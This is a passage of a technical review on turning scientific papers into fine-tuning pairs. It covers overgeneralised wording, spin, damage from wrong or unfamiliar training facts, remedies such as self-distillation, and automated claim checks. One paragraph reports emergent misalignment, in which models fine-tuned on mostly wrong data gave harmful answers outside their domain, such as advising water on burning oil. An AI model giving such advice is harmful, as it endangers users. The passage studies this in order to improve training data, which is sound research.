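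*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a judge would reject pairs that are too broad. In the study, 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine on three five-point scales: how widely the finding applied, how credible it was, and its impact, meaning how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. Each conclusion had a generic version, a past-tense version and a version hedged with "might" or "the study suggests".

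The two models rated generic conclusions higher than laypeople did on all three scales, while experts in the relevant fields tended to rate them lower. The table shows the difference from laypeople's ratings in points.

| Group | Generalisability | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (could be chance) |
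| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

A high generalisability rating for a generic sentence isn't necessarily a mistake, because a generic sentence does make a broader claim than a sentence about one sample. A judge that rated generic sentences as broader could detect when a completion went further than its passage, but it would also have to rate past-tense sentences as narrower. Changing a generic conclusion to the past tense lowered psychologists' generalisability ratings by about half a point more than laypeople's. Relative to laypeople's ratings, the models' ratings rose, by 0.20 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.28 for DeepSeek. A judge that treats "lowered" and "lowers" as equally general is unlikely to reject a pair that swaps them.

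The raters saw each conclusion without its source, whereas a judge can compare a pair with the passage. Direct comparison seems to work better. In the study by Belem and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini saw an original and a rewritten text without knowing which was which, and decided which sounded more certain. Its answers matched the average human judgement more closely than a typical individual's (a correlation of 0.47 against 0.34). Both correlations are modest, so people often disagree about certainty too. For scope, it would make sense to ask the judge whether the completion covers more people or conditions than the passage, rather than ask for a general quality score.

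### When the paper itself claims too much

Grawitch argues that Peters and Chin-Yee set the wrong standard. A summary has to leave things out, and readers expect some interpretation as well as compression. Researchers write abstracts cautiously and generalise more freely in their discussion sections, so a summary that goes beyond the abstract may only contain an inference the researchers would accept. In Grawitch's view, the study detects changes in wording but can't distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference.

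The last point is right, and Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generic claims are appropriate when the evidence supports them. A rule against the present tense would reject pairs about well-established facts. But the objection doesn't explain all the results, because the model summaries of full articles also had broader conclusions than the articles (odds ratio 6.72). The objection is also weaker for memory pairs, because the fine-tuned model learns only what is in the pair, whereas someone who reads a summary can look up the paper.

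Abstracts may be less cautious than the rest of a paper. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a language model usually interpreted the main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The study used only one model and one publisher's journals. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use.

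If a paper overgeneralises, a faithful pair will too. Of the 100 abstracts from *Nature*, *Science* and similar journals in Peters and Chin-Yee's sample, 88 already had at least one broad conclusion by their criteria. Medical researchers call a distorted presentation of results "spin", which includes claiming a treatment's effect for people the trial did not study. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) cites audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis.

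Spin affects language models, at least older ones, more than it affects experts. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 22 models the abstracts of 30 cancer trials with no significant main result, both in their original form, with spin, and rewritten without it. The models rated the treatment's likely benefit from 0 to 10. Spin raised their ratings by an average of 3.38 points, compared with 0.71 for experts in an earlier study. It also carried over into the models' plain-language summaries. Even models that were good at detecting spin when asked were influenced by it. Asking a model to check for spin before rating the treatment reduced the effect to 1.14 points, so a generator might also do better if it first compared the paper's conclusion with its results.

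### Wording that keeps the limits

A pair can keep the limits of a finding without becoming much longer. LLaMA 3.3 70B described dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood-sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes. The abstract's conclusion was narrower, and a faithful version could read: "Over 26 weeks, weekly dulaglutide (0.75 or 1.5 mg) controlled blood sugar better than placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes." This is four words longer than LLaMA's sentence, but it includes the dose, comparison and duration, and leaves out the general claim of safety.

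A pair can also include the size of an effect and its uncertainty. One of the cancer abstracts describes treatment A as "at least as effective" as treatment B, although the trial found no significant difference. A better pair would have this prompt: "In postmenopausal women whose advanced breast cancer had progressed on earlier hormone treatment, did A delay progression longer than B?" The completion could be: "A trial of 400 women did not show that it did. The hazard ratio for progression was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14)." That is an 8% lower rate of progression on A, with an interval from 26% lower to 14% higher. Keeping the abstract's ratios unchanged also lets software search for them there.

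This pair puts the population in the prompt, which keeps the completion short. But if the loss counts only the completion, the pair doesn't directly train the model to state those limits. A developer could add some pairs with broad prompts and narrow completions. For the blood-pressure trial, the prompt could be "Does the drug lower systolic pressure in adults?" and the completion "In a 12-week trial in adults over 65 already taking a diuretic, it lowered pressure by 4 mm Hg more than placebo. The trial did not include younger adults." This suggestion follows from how the loss works, but none of these studies tested it.

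When Peters and colleagues asked how best to report a significant finding with a medium effect, 64% of the people who chose an option preferred "this study suggests", which ties the result to the study, and only 6% preferred a generic claim. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic claim 52% of the time. Many people disliked "might" because it conveyed so little. The past tense only partly solves the problem, because laypeople still took past-tense findings to apply much more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did.

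Some pipelines remove wording that people prefer. *SciQAG*, for example, has a rule that rejects the phrase "this study". Wording such as "A 12-week trial in adults over 65 found" would pass that rule and still show that the result comes from one trial.

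## What wrong or unfamiliar facts do to the fine-tuned model

A wrong training pair can teach the model a false claim and may also make its other answers worse. A correct pair can also make other answers worse if it states a fact the model did not already know. Developers need to distinguish these two causes because removing errors from the dataset would fix only the first. The experiments that separate them used everyday questions, school arithmetic and encyclopedia facts rather than pairs made from research papers, so they show what can happen but not how often it happens with such pairs.

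### Wrong answers in the training data

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on questions and answers about finance, health, law and computer code. Three experts had labelled the answers as correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong. Each training set had 6,000 examples, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were wrong. A language-model judge graded each fine-tuned model's answers to new questions in its domain, on a scale from "excellent" to "dangerous". The table shows the results for obviously wrong data, with about 100 graded answers in each case.

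| Wrong training data | Finance: excellent | Finance: poor or dangerous | Health: excellent | Health: poor or dangerous | Law: excellent | Law: poor or dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 89 | 0 | 92 | 0 | 78 | 0 |
| 10% | 16 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 25% | 14 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 50% | 17 | 10 | 32 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| 75% | 6 | 57 | 14 | 55 | 5 | 41 |
| 90% | 2 | 84 | 8 | 75 | 0 | 90 |

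Ouyang and colleagues conclude that as little as 10% wrong data causes a dramatic drop in performance, but elsewhere in the paper they call the effects of 10% to 25% insignificant. The results in the table help explain the contradiction. With 10% wrong data, far fewer answers were excellent, but nearly all the rest were still good, and none was poor or dangerous.

The drop in excellent answers may have little to do with the errors. The original GPT-4o had no extra training, and Ouyang and colleagues did not compare it with a model fine-tuned on correct answers alone. Fine-tuning teaches a model to copy the length and style of the training answers, and the judge may have preferred GPT-4o's own style. In finance, the number of excellent answers fell from 89 to 16 with 10% wrong data, then was 14 and 17 as the share rose to 50%. If the errors had caused the drop, it should have grown with the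 share of wrong data.

The harm is much clearer once half the data is wrong. In the code domain, for example, the original model gave poor or dangerous answers 4% of the time. This rate was 3% after training on data that was 10% wrong, 10% when half the data was wrong, and 49% when 90% was wrong.

This kind of test uses general questions about each domain, so it can miss the damage that matters most for memory pairs. If 10% of the pairs in a dataset about drugs contain a wrong result, the fine-tuned model could answer general medical questions well and still give the wrong figure for each drug in those pairs.

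Errors in pairs made from papers are usually subtle, and subtle errors seemed to do less harm than obvious ones to answers within the domain. When 75% of the law data was wrong, 10 answers were poor or dangerous after training on subtle errors, compared with 41 after training on obvious ones. But the judge may also have missed more of the subtle errors.

Wrong data can also affect a model's behaviour outside the domain it was fine-tuned on, which researchers call emergent misalignment. One model fine-tuned on mostly wrong finance answers recommended pouring water on burning oil. When 90% of the legal answers in the training data were subtly wrong, the judge rated 46.5% of the model's replies to unrelated questions as harmful. The rate was zero in both finance and law when half the data or less was wrong. This effect seems unlikely at the error rates found in datasets made from papers, especially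 since much of the wrong data in these tests was reckless advice rather than misread numbers.

### Wrong reasoning, and how reinforcement learning repaired it

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, did include models fine-tuned on correct data alone. They used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with worked solutions. A program inserted an error into one step of a solution and usually carried it through to the final answer. The errors were of six types that the researchers had seen in a model's own work:

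- an arithmetic mistake;
- a number that came from nowhere;
- the wrong operation, such as multiplying instead of dividing;
- a number from the problem used in the wrong place;
- an unnecessary step;
- a missing step.

The number from nowhere resembles invented content, and the misplaced number resembles misattribution within a paper.

Misra and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on 361 versions of the data. They varied the type of error, its position, the share of corrupted examples, and whether the steps, the final answer or both were wrong. Accuracy fell as each of the six error types became more common. With correct data, the model solved 43.6% of the test problems in at least one of two attempts. When every example was corrupted, it solved 13.8% on average. Introducing numbers with no basis did somewhat less harm than the other errors. Correct steps followed by a wrong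 final answer did the most harm.

The team then trained each model further with reinforcement learning. The model attempted each problem eight times, a program compared its final answers with the correct one, and training made the successful attempts more likely. Average accuracy rose to about 60% regardless of how corrupted the earlier data had been. The model first trained on correct data reached 60.7%, and the worst of those trained on corrupted data finished only 1.8 percentage points lower.

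Fine-tuning seems to have helped mainly by teaching the model how to lay out a solution. With reinforcement learning alone, the model reached only 35.0%. When Misra and colleagues first fine-tuned it on eight very short examples with the right layout but wrong sums, it reached 69.3% after reinforcement learning. They therefore suggest that developers could tolerate some reasoning errors in generated data, as long as the layout is intact and a program can check the final answers later.

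Most findings from papers don't meet that condition. The reinforcement learning used the original, uncorrupted GSM8K answers. A developer who had a reliable answer for every training pair could correct the pairs instead. If the answers came from the faulty pairs, reinforcement learning would reward the model for repeating their errors.

The method also depends on the model sometimes reaching the right answer by itself. A model can calculate the total length of 300 4-inch bread rolls, but it can't deduce that a new drug lowered blood pressure by 6 mm Hg. It would have to guess, and training on a correct guess would teach it a number rather than a way of reasoning. The method works better for answers the model can calculate from numbers in the prompt, such as the difference between the drug and placebo groups.

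### Correcting a false fact later

A developer who finds a wrong pair after training could train the model on a corrected version. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested a similar procedure on eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and fine-tuned the models on ten differently worded sentences about each. They then replaced the answer in every sentence and continued training.

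The models gave the new answer to open questions. But when asked whether the old answer was correct, they often still answered yes, and they also answered yes for the new one. The new sentences never stated that the old answer was wrong. A model corrected from 5 to 6 mm Hg might therefore answer "6" when asked for the figure but confirm 5 if a user suggests it. A developer should test with both kinds of question. Adding pairs that explicitly reject the old answer might help, though Davidson and colleagues did not test this.

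The developer can avoid the problem by removing the faulty pair and fine-tuning the original model again, but has to find the pair first. Some methods estimate which training examples most influenced an output. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared several of these methods in *DATE-LM* and found that none was best for every task and that simpler techniques sometimes worked as well. If the developer has stored the source passage with each pair, it is easier to start by searching those records for the drug and the number.

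### True facts that the model did not know

Fine-tuning on an error-free dataset can still make a model less accurate. The standard demonstration is an experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used factual questions based on Wikidata, a public database, and took the database's answers as correct. Before training, they measured how reliably PaLM 2-S, a Google model, already answered each question correctly.

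To do this, they asked the model each question with ten different sets of sample questions and answers. For each set, they recorded one answer with no randomness (a temperature of 0) and 16 with some (a temperature of 0.5). This gave four categories.

| Category | Definition | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right at temperature 0 | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
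| Maybe known | Sometimes right at temperature 0 | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right at temperature 0, but sometimes right at 0.5 | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so a lower score meant that the model had become worse at using what it had learned before fine-tuning.

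The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. After five to ten epochs (passes through the data), when accuracy on a separate set of questions was highest, it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 epochs it had learned everything, and the unknown facts had done clear harm. A simple equation describes the pattern:

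accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the number of known facts the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and u is the same fraction for unknown facts. When half the training facts are unknown, the equation gives an accuracy of about 40.6% for a model that has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones. The predicted accuracy falls to 36.4% once the model has learned the unknown facts too.

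When every training fact was unknown to the model, its accuracy on test facts it had known well was 95.6% if training stopped early, but 55.8% after 50 epochs.

Stopping training early is therefore an easy way to avoid the harm, but it works because the model hasn't yet learned the new facts. This may not matter for reading pairs, but the developer uses memory pairs to teach the model the findings, so stopping early defeats their purpose.

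Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, found a similar effect with ordinary instructions and longer answers. They split each training answer into claims and tested which ones the model, Qwen 3 4B, could already recall. They then made three versions of the data, in which all, half or none of the factual claims were known. After training, each model wrote biographies of 500 people, and software checked the claims against Wikipedia. The share of supported claims was 51.8% after training only on known claims, 39.5% after training on the even mix and 39.1% after training only on unknown claims.

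Half as many unknown claims did about as much harm as a full set. The model trained only on known claims did better partly because it refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies, while the other two models refused 13 and 4. It also made fewer supported claims in total than either of them.

### How a new fact can displace an old one

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the 2024 experiment with newer open models and looked for the cause. They kept only the two extremes of the original four categories. Their training set had 8,000 highly known facts, which mainly taught the model the question format, and 8,000 unknown ones. They measured how much the model forgot using other highly known facts that were left out of the fine-tuning data. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model answered the same question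 correctly before fine-tuning.

In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy on the separate group peaked at 93% in the first epochs, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training set had only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended at 85% to 86% with the mixed data and 95% to 97% with known facts only.

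The team compared three possible explanations: fine-tuning might teach the model to answer whether or not it knows the answer, the model might run out of room for facts, or new facts might disturb old ones that the model represents in a similar way. To do this, the team taught the model that invented places were in certain countries. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, made from parts of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had codes such as Loc_fcfb46ee.

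With a million new facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while the codes reduced it by no more than 4. The model learned the same number of facts in both cases, so neither a habit of answering nor a lack of room would explain the difference. The team also tested names in between, made by replacing parts of the realistic names with pieces of code. Before training, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of the names were to those of real cities, where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. The table shows the results with 10,000 new facts.

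| Type of name | Average similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, with two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, with one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. The network represents each subject, such as a city, as a list of numbers called a key, and the memory turns the key into a score for every possible answer. A training step on a new fact changes the score of an answer for an old subject by approximately

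change = η × A × (k_new · k_old)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and A measures how strongly the step favours that answer. The last term is the overlap between the two subjects' keys. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, and its key overlaps with Milan's, the score for "Greece" also rises for Milan. The model forgets where Milan is if that score overtakes the one for "Italy". If the overlap is close to zero, learning the new fact barely changes the old one.

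In this account, the facts most at risk are those whose correct answer has only a small lead. Consistent with this, the smaller model's accuracy during fine-tuning fell by about 21 points on "maybe known" facts, compared with about 13 points on highly known facts.

This is a problem for pairs made from papers, because their subjects often resemble ones already covered in the model's training. Drugs of the same class often have similar names, and a new trial may test an old drug. The experiment used places and countries, so the size of the effect in medicine or materials science is unknown.

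A smaller study suggests that the distribution of new facts also matters. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that the model hallucinated more when all the facts of one type in the training data were new, and that this mattered more than the overall share of new facts. After such training, the model paid less attention to the key name in a question and relied more on the words around it. Adding a few known facts late in training largely reversed this. A dataset about a newly discovered material could easily have the same problem, since every value in it would be new to the model.

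The old facts may not disappear completely. When Davidson and colleagues continued training their models on unrelated facts, the models soon became poor at producing the facts they had learned earlier but remained much better at recognising them. A true-or-false test could therefore underestimate the loss.

### Ways to keep the old facts

Kaplan and colleagues tested two remedies. In self-distillation, the developer saves a copy of the model early in training and then penalises the model for moving too far from that copy's predictions:

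total loss = ordinary loss + λ × difference from the copy's predictions

The difference is between the probabilities that the model and the copy give to each possible next token. The weight λ, set to 1 in the main experiment, controls the strength of the penalty. The team made the copy after one epoch on known facts, when the model had learned the format but no new facts.

The other remedy is to freeze part of the network, leaving its parameters unchanged. The team trained only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and froze the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The table gives the final results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, including those for LoRA, a common method that trains only a small set of added parameters.

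| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| LoRA, best setting | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known facts only | none in the data | 95.8% |

Self-distillation is the better choice for memory pairs because the model learns nearly all the new facts. Freezing protects the old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones, so it is better suited to teaching a format or a reading skill. It may also be harder to apply to larger models. Kaplan and colleagues report that freezing everything except the attention layers wasn't enough for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they had to train only one component within those layers.

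Both remedies also worked when the model was fine-tuned on 15,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Accuracy on a set of known facts ended at 79.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% when only the attention layers were trained. A judge rated the self-distilled model's answers about as highly as the ordinary model's, and the attention-only model's slightly lower.

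Neither remedy filters out false facts. If a pair gives the wrong fall in blood pressure, a model trained with self-distillation should learn the wrong figure about as well as it would the correct one. Self-distillation protects what the model already knows when it trains on new pairs, but the developer still has to check those pairs.

Becker and colleagues instead removed unfamiliar claims from the training answers. For each claim, another model wrote five questions, and the model to be fine-tuned answered each twice. A claim stayed if at least two questions produced an answer that supported it and no more than two produced one that contradicted it. About 79% of the factual claims passed, and a rewriting model deleted the rest from the answers.

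In the biography test, this raised the share of supported claims from 36.0% to 56.2% compared with fine-tuning on the original answers. However, refusals rose from 4 to 252 out of 500, and the total number of supported claims fell by about half. The model also became better at refusing questions about things that don't exist, but it refused more questions it should have answered.

This filter would remove most of the new findings from memory pairs made from papers. It would remove nothing from a faithful reading pair, because Becker and colleagues test only claims that the prompt does not contain. Keeping the passage in the prompt may therefore avoid much of the harm from unfamiliar facts, although none of these experiments compared reading pairs with memory pairs directly.

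### Released scientific models compared with general ones

SciFactCheck, a benchmark that Abu Ahmad and colleagues published in June 2026, compares finished scientific models with the general models they were built from, whereas the controlled experiments changed one thing at a time. It has 2,500 prompts, one per concept, with 500 concepts in each of five fields, from engineering to the humanities. Most of the concepts come from highly cited review papers. For each concept, a model writes a paragraph of about 200 words without being given any sources, then lists references to support it.

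The benchmark covers three types of hallucination. For unverifiable claims, software splits the paragraph into single claims and checks them against the review paper and, for some models, also against web search results. For overclaiming, the benchmark indirectly measures how certain the wording sounds and what probability the model assigned to the words it wrote. For false attribution, the software looks up each reference in Crossref, a large index of publications, and counts it as valid if a sufficiently similar title exists.

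Abu Ahmad and colleagues tested 18 models, including seven pairs of a general model and a scientific one. Each cell in the table gives the general model's result first. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| General model → scientific model | Claims supported by the review paper | Citation score | References listed per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B → SciTulu 7B | 0.627 → 0.632 | 0.059 → 0.013 | 1.1 → 0.2 |
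| Tulu 2 70B → SciTulu 70B | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.300 → 0.177 | 5.1 → 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → OpenScholar 8B | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.400 → 0.327 | 9.3 → 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → SciLitLLM 7B | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.250 → 0.212 | 8.0 → 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B → SciLitLLM 14B | 0.667 → 0.604 | 0.323 → 0.278 | 5.7 → 5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B → S1-Base 8B | 0.671 → 0.605 | 0.274 → 0.164 | 12.5 → 5.9 |
| Qwen3 32B → S1-Base 32B | 0.660 → 0.608 | 0.373 → 0.231 | 7.7 → 5.7 |

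All seven scientific models had lower citation scores than their general counterparts. On supported claims, five were worse and the two SciTulu models were about the same. The web search check covered only three pairs. SciLitLLM 7B scored lower than its counterpart (0.549 against 0.594), as did SciTulu 70B (0.653 against 0.662), but OpenScholar scored higher (0.629 against 0.604). Abu Ahmad and colleagues think OpenScholar did better because it is designed to retrieve documents.

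They also conclude that scientific models are less confident internally but use more assertive language. This is true of the averages, but only two of the seven pairs, SciTulu 7B and S1-Base 8B, show both changes clearly. Even in those two, the certainty of the wording rose by only about 0.06 on a scale from 1 to 6.

### Why a low citation score may not mean more false references

The citation score combines two quantities. Precision is the share of listed references that exist. Recall is the number of real references divided by five, the median number listed, with a maximum of 1. The score is

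2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that lists two references, both real, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4, so it scores 0.57. A model that lists five references, two of them fake, scores 0.60. The model with no fake references gets the lower score because its list is shorter.

SciTulu 70B listed 2.1 references per prompt, compared with 5.1 for its general counterpart, so its score could have fallen even if it had invented a smaller share of its references. SciTulu 7B listed almost none. The other five scientific models still listed more than five on average, so short lists explain less of their decline.

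Missing lists also had some effect. S1-Base 32B gave no usable references for 304 of the 2,500 prompts, compared with 3 for Qwen3 32B. If those prompts scored zero and were otherwise typical, they would account for about a third of the difference between the two models. The rest would have to come from shorter lists for the other prompts or from a larger share of false references.

### How well the software agreed with people

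Abu Ahmad and colleagues tested their software in a small human study. Two people with at least a bachelor's degree in the relevant field judged each of 958 claims from two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity's Sonar. They decided whether the claim was worth checking scientifically and, if so, whether the evidence supported it.

The table gives raw agreement and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree.

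| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, on whether a claim is worth checking | 77% | 0.29 |
| Two people, on whether it is supported | 72% | 0.30 |
| People and the web search check | 69% | 0.27 |
| People and the review paper check | 61% | 0.05 |

Only the check against the review paper scored claims for all seven pairs, and it agreed with people hardly more than chance would predict. A review paper doesn't cover everything that is true about its subject, so this check can reject correct claims. The web search check did better, but the human raters saw the same search results, which may have raised the agreement. Its sources also varied in quality, and the site it used most often for the arts and humanities was Facebook.

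Random mistakes by the software would tend to hide a difference between two models rather than create one, so the decline in five pairs may still be real. But the software could favour a certain writing style. For instance, both claim checks penalise responses with few claims, and the SciLitLLM models wrote shorter paragraphs than their counterparts.

The citation check was more reliable. It matched a person's judgment on 104 of 115 references from SciTulu 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Only 35 of the 115 existed, and 25 of those were relevant to the concept. There is therefore stronger evidence for the decline in citation scores than for the decline in supported claims, although the citation score also depends on the length of the reference list.

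### Whether faulty training data caused the decline

Fine-tuning on scientific data can make a model cite worse even when a generator has not introduced errors into that data. SciTulu's developers started from Tulu 2 and fine-tuned it on 35,357 examples from *SciRIFF*, whose answers come from human annotators, and the same number of general examples. The general examples came from a collection that Tulu 2 had already trained on, though other language models had written some of them. SciTulu's citation scores fell at both model sizes.

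A more likely explanation is forgetting, or a change in the form of the answers. *SciRIFF* also fine-tuned Tulu 2 on the scientific examples alone. The average score on general tests, such as reasoning and coding, fell from 47.8 to 33.3 for the 7B model and from 69.8 to 56.9 for the 70B model. Adding the general examples brought the scores back to 47.5 and 68.3. Even carefully annotated data can therefore weaken abilities that it doesn't exercise. The scientific tasks usually require structured output and offer no practice in listing references from memory. The general tests did not measure that ability.

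SciTulu's results on supported claims also match what the experiments with unfamiliar facts would predict. It learned mainly from reading pairs, which didn't require it to memorise new findings, and its claim scores barely changed. The five models whose claim scores fell had different training data. The SciLitLLM models were trained further on textbooks and journals, the S1-Base models on 170 million scientific documents, and OpenScholar on 130,000 generated examples.

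But these models also differ in their starting points, training methods and mix of data, and both SciLitLLM and OpenScholar used *SciRIFF* as well. Measuring the effect of conversion errors would require fine-tuning two copies of the same model on pairs from the same papers, one with the generator's errors left in and the other with them corrected. Testing both copies on the affected findings and on unrelated facts would show how much harm the errors did beyond the effect of learning new facts.

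## How well automated checks catch errors

Most developers can't afford to have people check every pair, so they use software to find the faulty ones. A check is judged by its recall, the share of all errors that it flags, and its precision, the share of flagged pairs that are actually wrong. If recall is low, errors stay in the training set, and if precision is low, good pairs are discarded. To measure either, someone has to find out which pairs are wrong, and few studies have done that thoroughly.

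### Comparing each claim with the source

The most direct check splits a completion into single claims. The correct blood-pressure completion, for example, would become four. A judge then compares each claim with the source passage and labels it as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. The gate rejects the pair if any claim fails, or if too few pass.

Splitting text into claims can lose information. For example, the claim "Pressure fell by 6 mm Hg on the drug" omits the diuretic mentioned in the prompt. The judge therefore needs both the claim and the prompt to check whether the prompt stated the conditions correctly.

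Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tested this kind of check on answers to 160 questions about European heart guidelines. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers from memory. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, split them into claims and compared each claim with five passages retrieved from the guidelines. The team tried four retrieval methods and ran each three times. GPT-4.1-mini's task was much like checking training pairs against a paper, but GPT-5.4's error rate is weak evidence of the error rate in training pairs, because the source was guidelines rather than papers and GPT-5.4 never saw the text.

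Across all runs, the judge flagged 606 claims as contradicting the guidelines. Masimov and colleagues reviewed every one and labelled 284 (47%) as real errors, which a physician confirmed. Another 235 claims were correct, and the judge had misread either the claim or the evidence. The remaining 87 agreed with another medical source or a different version of the guidelines.

A precision of about one half is tolerable for training data if papers are plentiful, because the developer loses about one good claim for every bad one. Missed errors are a bigger problem. To estimate how many there were, the physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the judge's verdicts, and found 5 wrong. The sample came from 300 accepted claims that a second judge had also checked. It included all 11 that the second judge disputed, of which 3 (27.3%) were wrong, and 89 of the other 289, of which 2 (2.2%)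 were wrong. Weighting the two groups by size gives

(11/300 × 27.3%) + (289/300 × 2.2%) ≈ 3.2%

with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 6.7%.

The 3.2% error rate among the claims the judge accepted is low, but most claims were right before the check. At that rate, the judge missed about 450 wrong claims among the 14,274 it accepted, and it caught 284. Its recall would then be about 39%, with a confidence interval from 23% to 75%. Masimov and colleagues also report that only 1.7% of the final answers contained a genuine error, but that figure counts only claims the judge was still flagging at the end. It leaves out the wrong claims the judge had accepted.

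The five missed errors were all small departures from the guidelines. Two answers gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. Another excluded 130 from a target blood pressure range, one overstated the strength of a recommendation, and one extended exercise advice to people with additional genotypes. The team estimates that directly comparing numbers and the wording of recommendations would have caught four of the five.

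Repeating the process found more errors. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct errors that the audit confirmed, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. However, each run seems to have started with a newly written answer, so some errors may not have been present in every run. The 59 also exclude any errors that the judge never flagged.

The pipeline rewrote flagged claims instead of deleting them, and the rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors still flagged in the final answers. In some cases the judge wrongly flagged a correct claim and the generator changed it into a wrong one. A training set doesn't need any particular pair, so the pipeline could avoid this risk by dropping flagged pairs.

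### The exact passage or a retrieved one

A pipeline that stores only the finished pair has to search for the evidence again when checking it, and may retrieve the wrong passage. In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (June 2026) measured how much difference storing the source passage makes. Their pipeline attaches the passage to each pair when the generator writes it, and a judge later checks the claims against that passage.

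The judges were tested on FaithDial, a set of conversational replies that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to a source. The table shows the largest judge's results on 3,507 replies. That judge was a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters.

| Check | Faithful replies that passed | Passed replies that were faithful | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims against the exact passage | 64.2% | 58.8% | 0.614 |
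| Claims against a retrieved passage | 61.5% | 56.6% | 0.590 |
| One overall score for faithfulness | 79.9% | 47.9% | 0.599 |
| General quality score | 14.0% | 27.2% | 0.184 |

F1 combines the two percentages with the same formula as SciFactCheck's citation score, so it is high only if both are high. In this test, F1 measures how well the check accepts faithful replies, so the columns are not the recall and precision for errors defined above.

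The exact passage had a small advantage with this judge and with a 27-billion-parameter one. With the smallest judge (14 billion), the retrieved passage did slightly better, at 0.514 against 0.494. When the judge worked through a checklist, a method called CheckEval, the exact passage was better with all three judges, and F1 reached 0.672 with the largest. The gain in accuracy is modest, but the pipeline already has the passage when it writes the pair, so keeping it takes little effort and saves a search.

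Of the replies that passed the best check in the table, 41% were unfaithful, but FaithDial contains far more unfaithful replies than a typical training set would. One very lenient judge passed 98.1% of the faithful replies, yet only 29.1% of all the replies it passed were faithful, so faithful replies must have made up at most about 30% of the test. The claim check with the exact passage must therefore have stopped at least 81% of the unfaithful replies.

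If the check did as well on a training set with 10% wrong pairs as it did on chat replies, about 3% of the pairs it accepted would be wrong, and it would reject 36% of the good pairs. Real pairs may be easier or harder to judge than chat replies, so these figures only illustrate how the same check can leave very different error rates.

### General quality scores

Many pipelines use a judge that rates the prompt and completion for qualities such as helpfulness and clarity without seeing the source paper. The judge can remove confusing questions and rambling answers, but not fluent answers with a wrong number.

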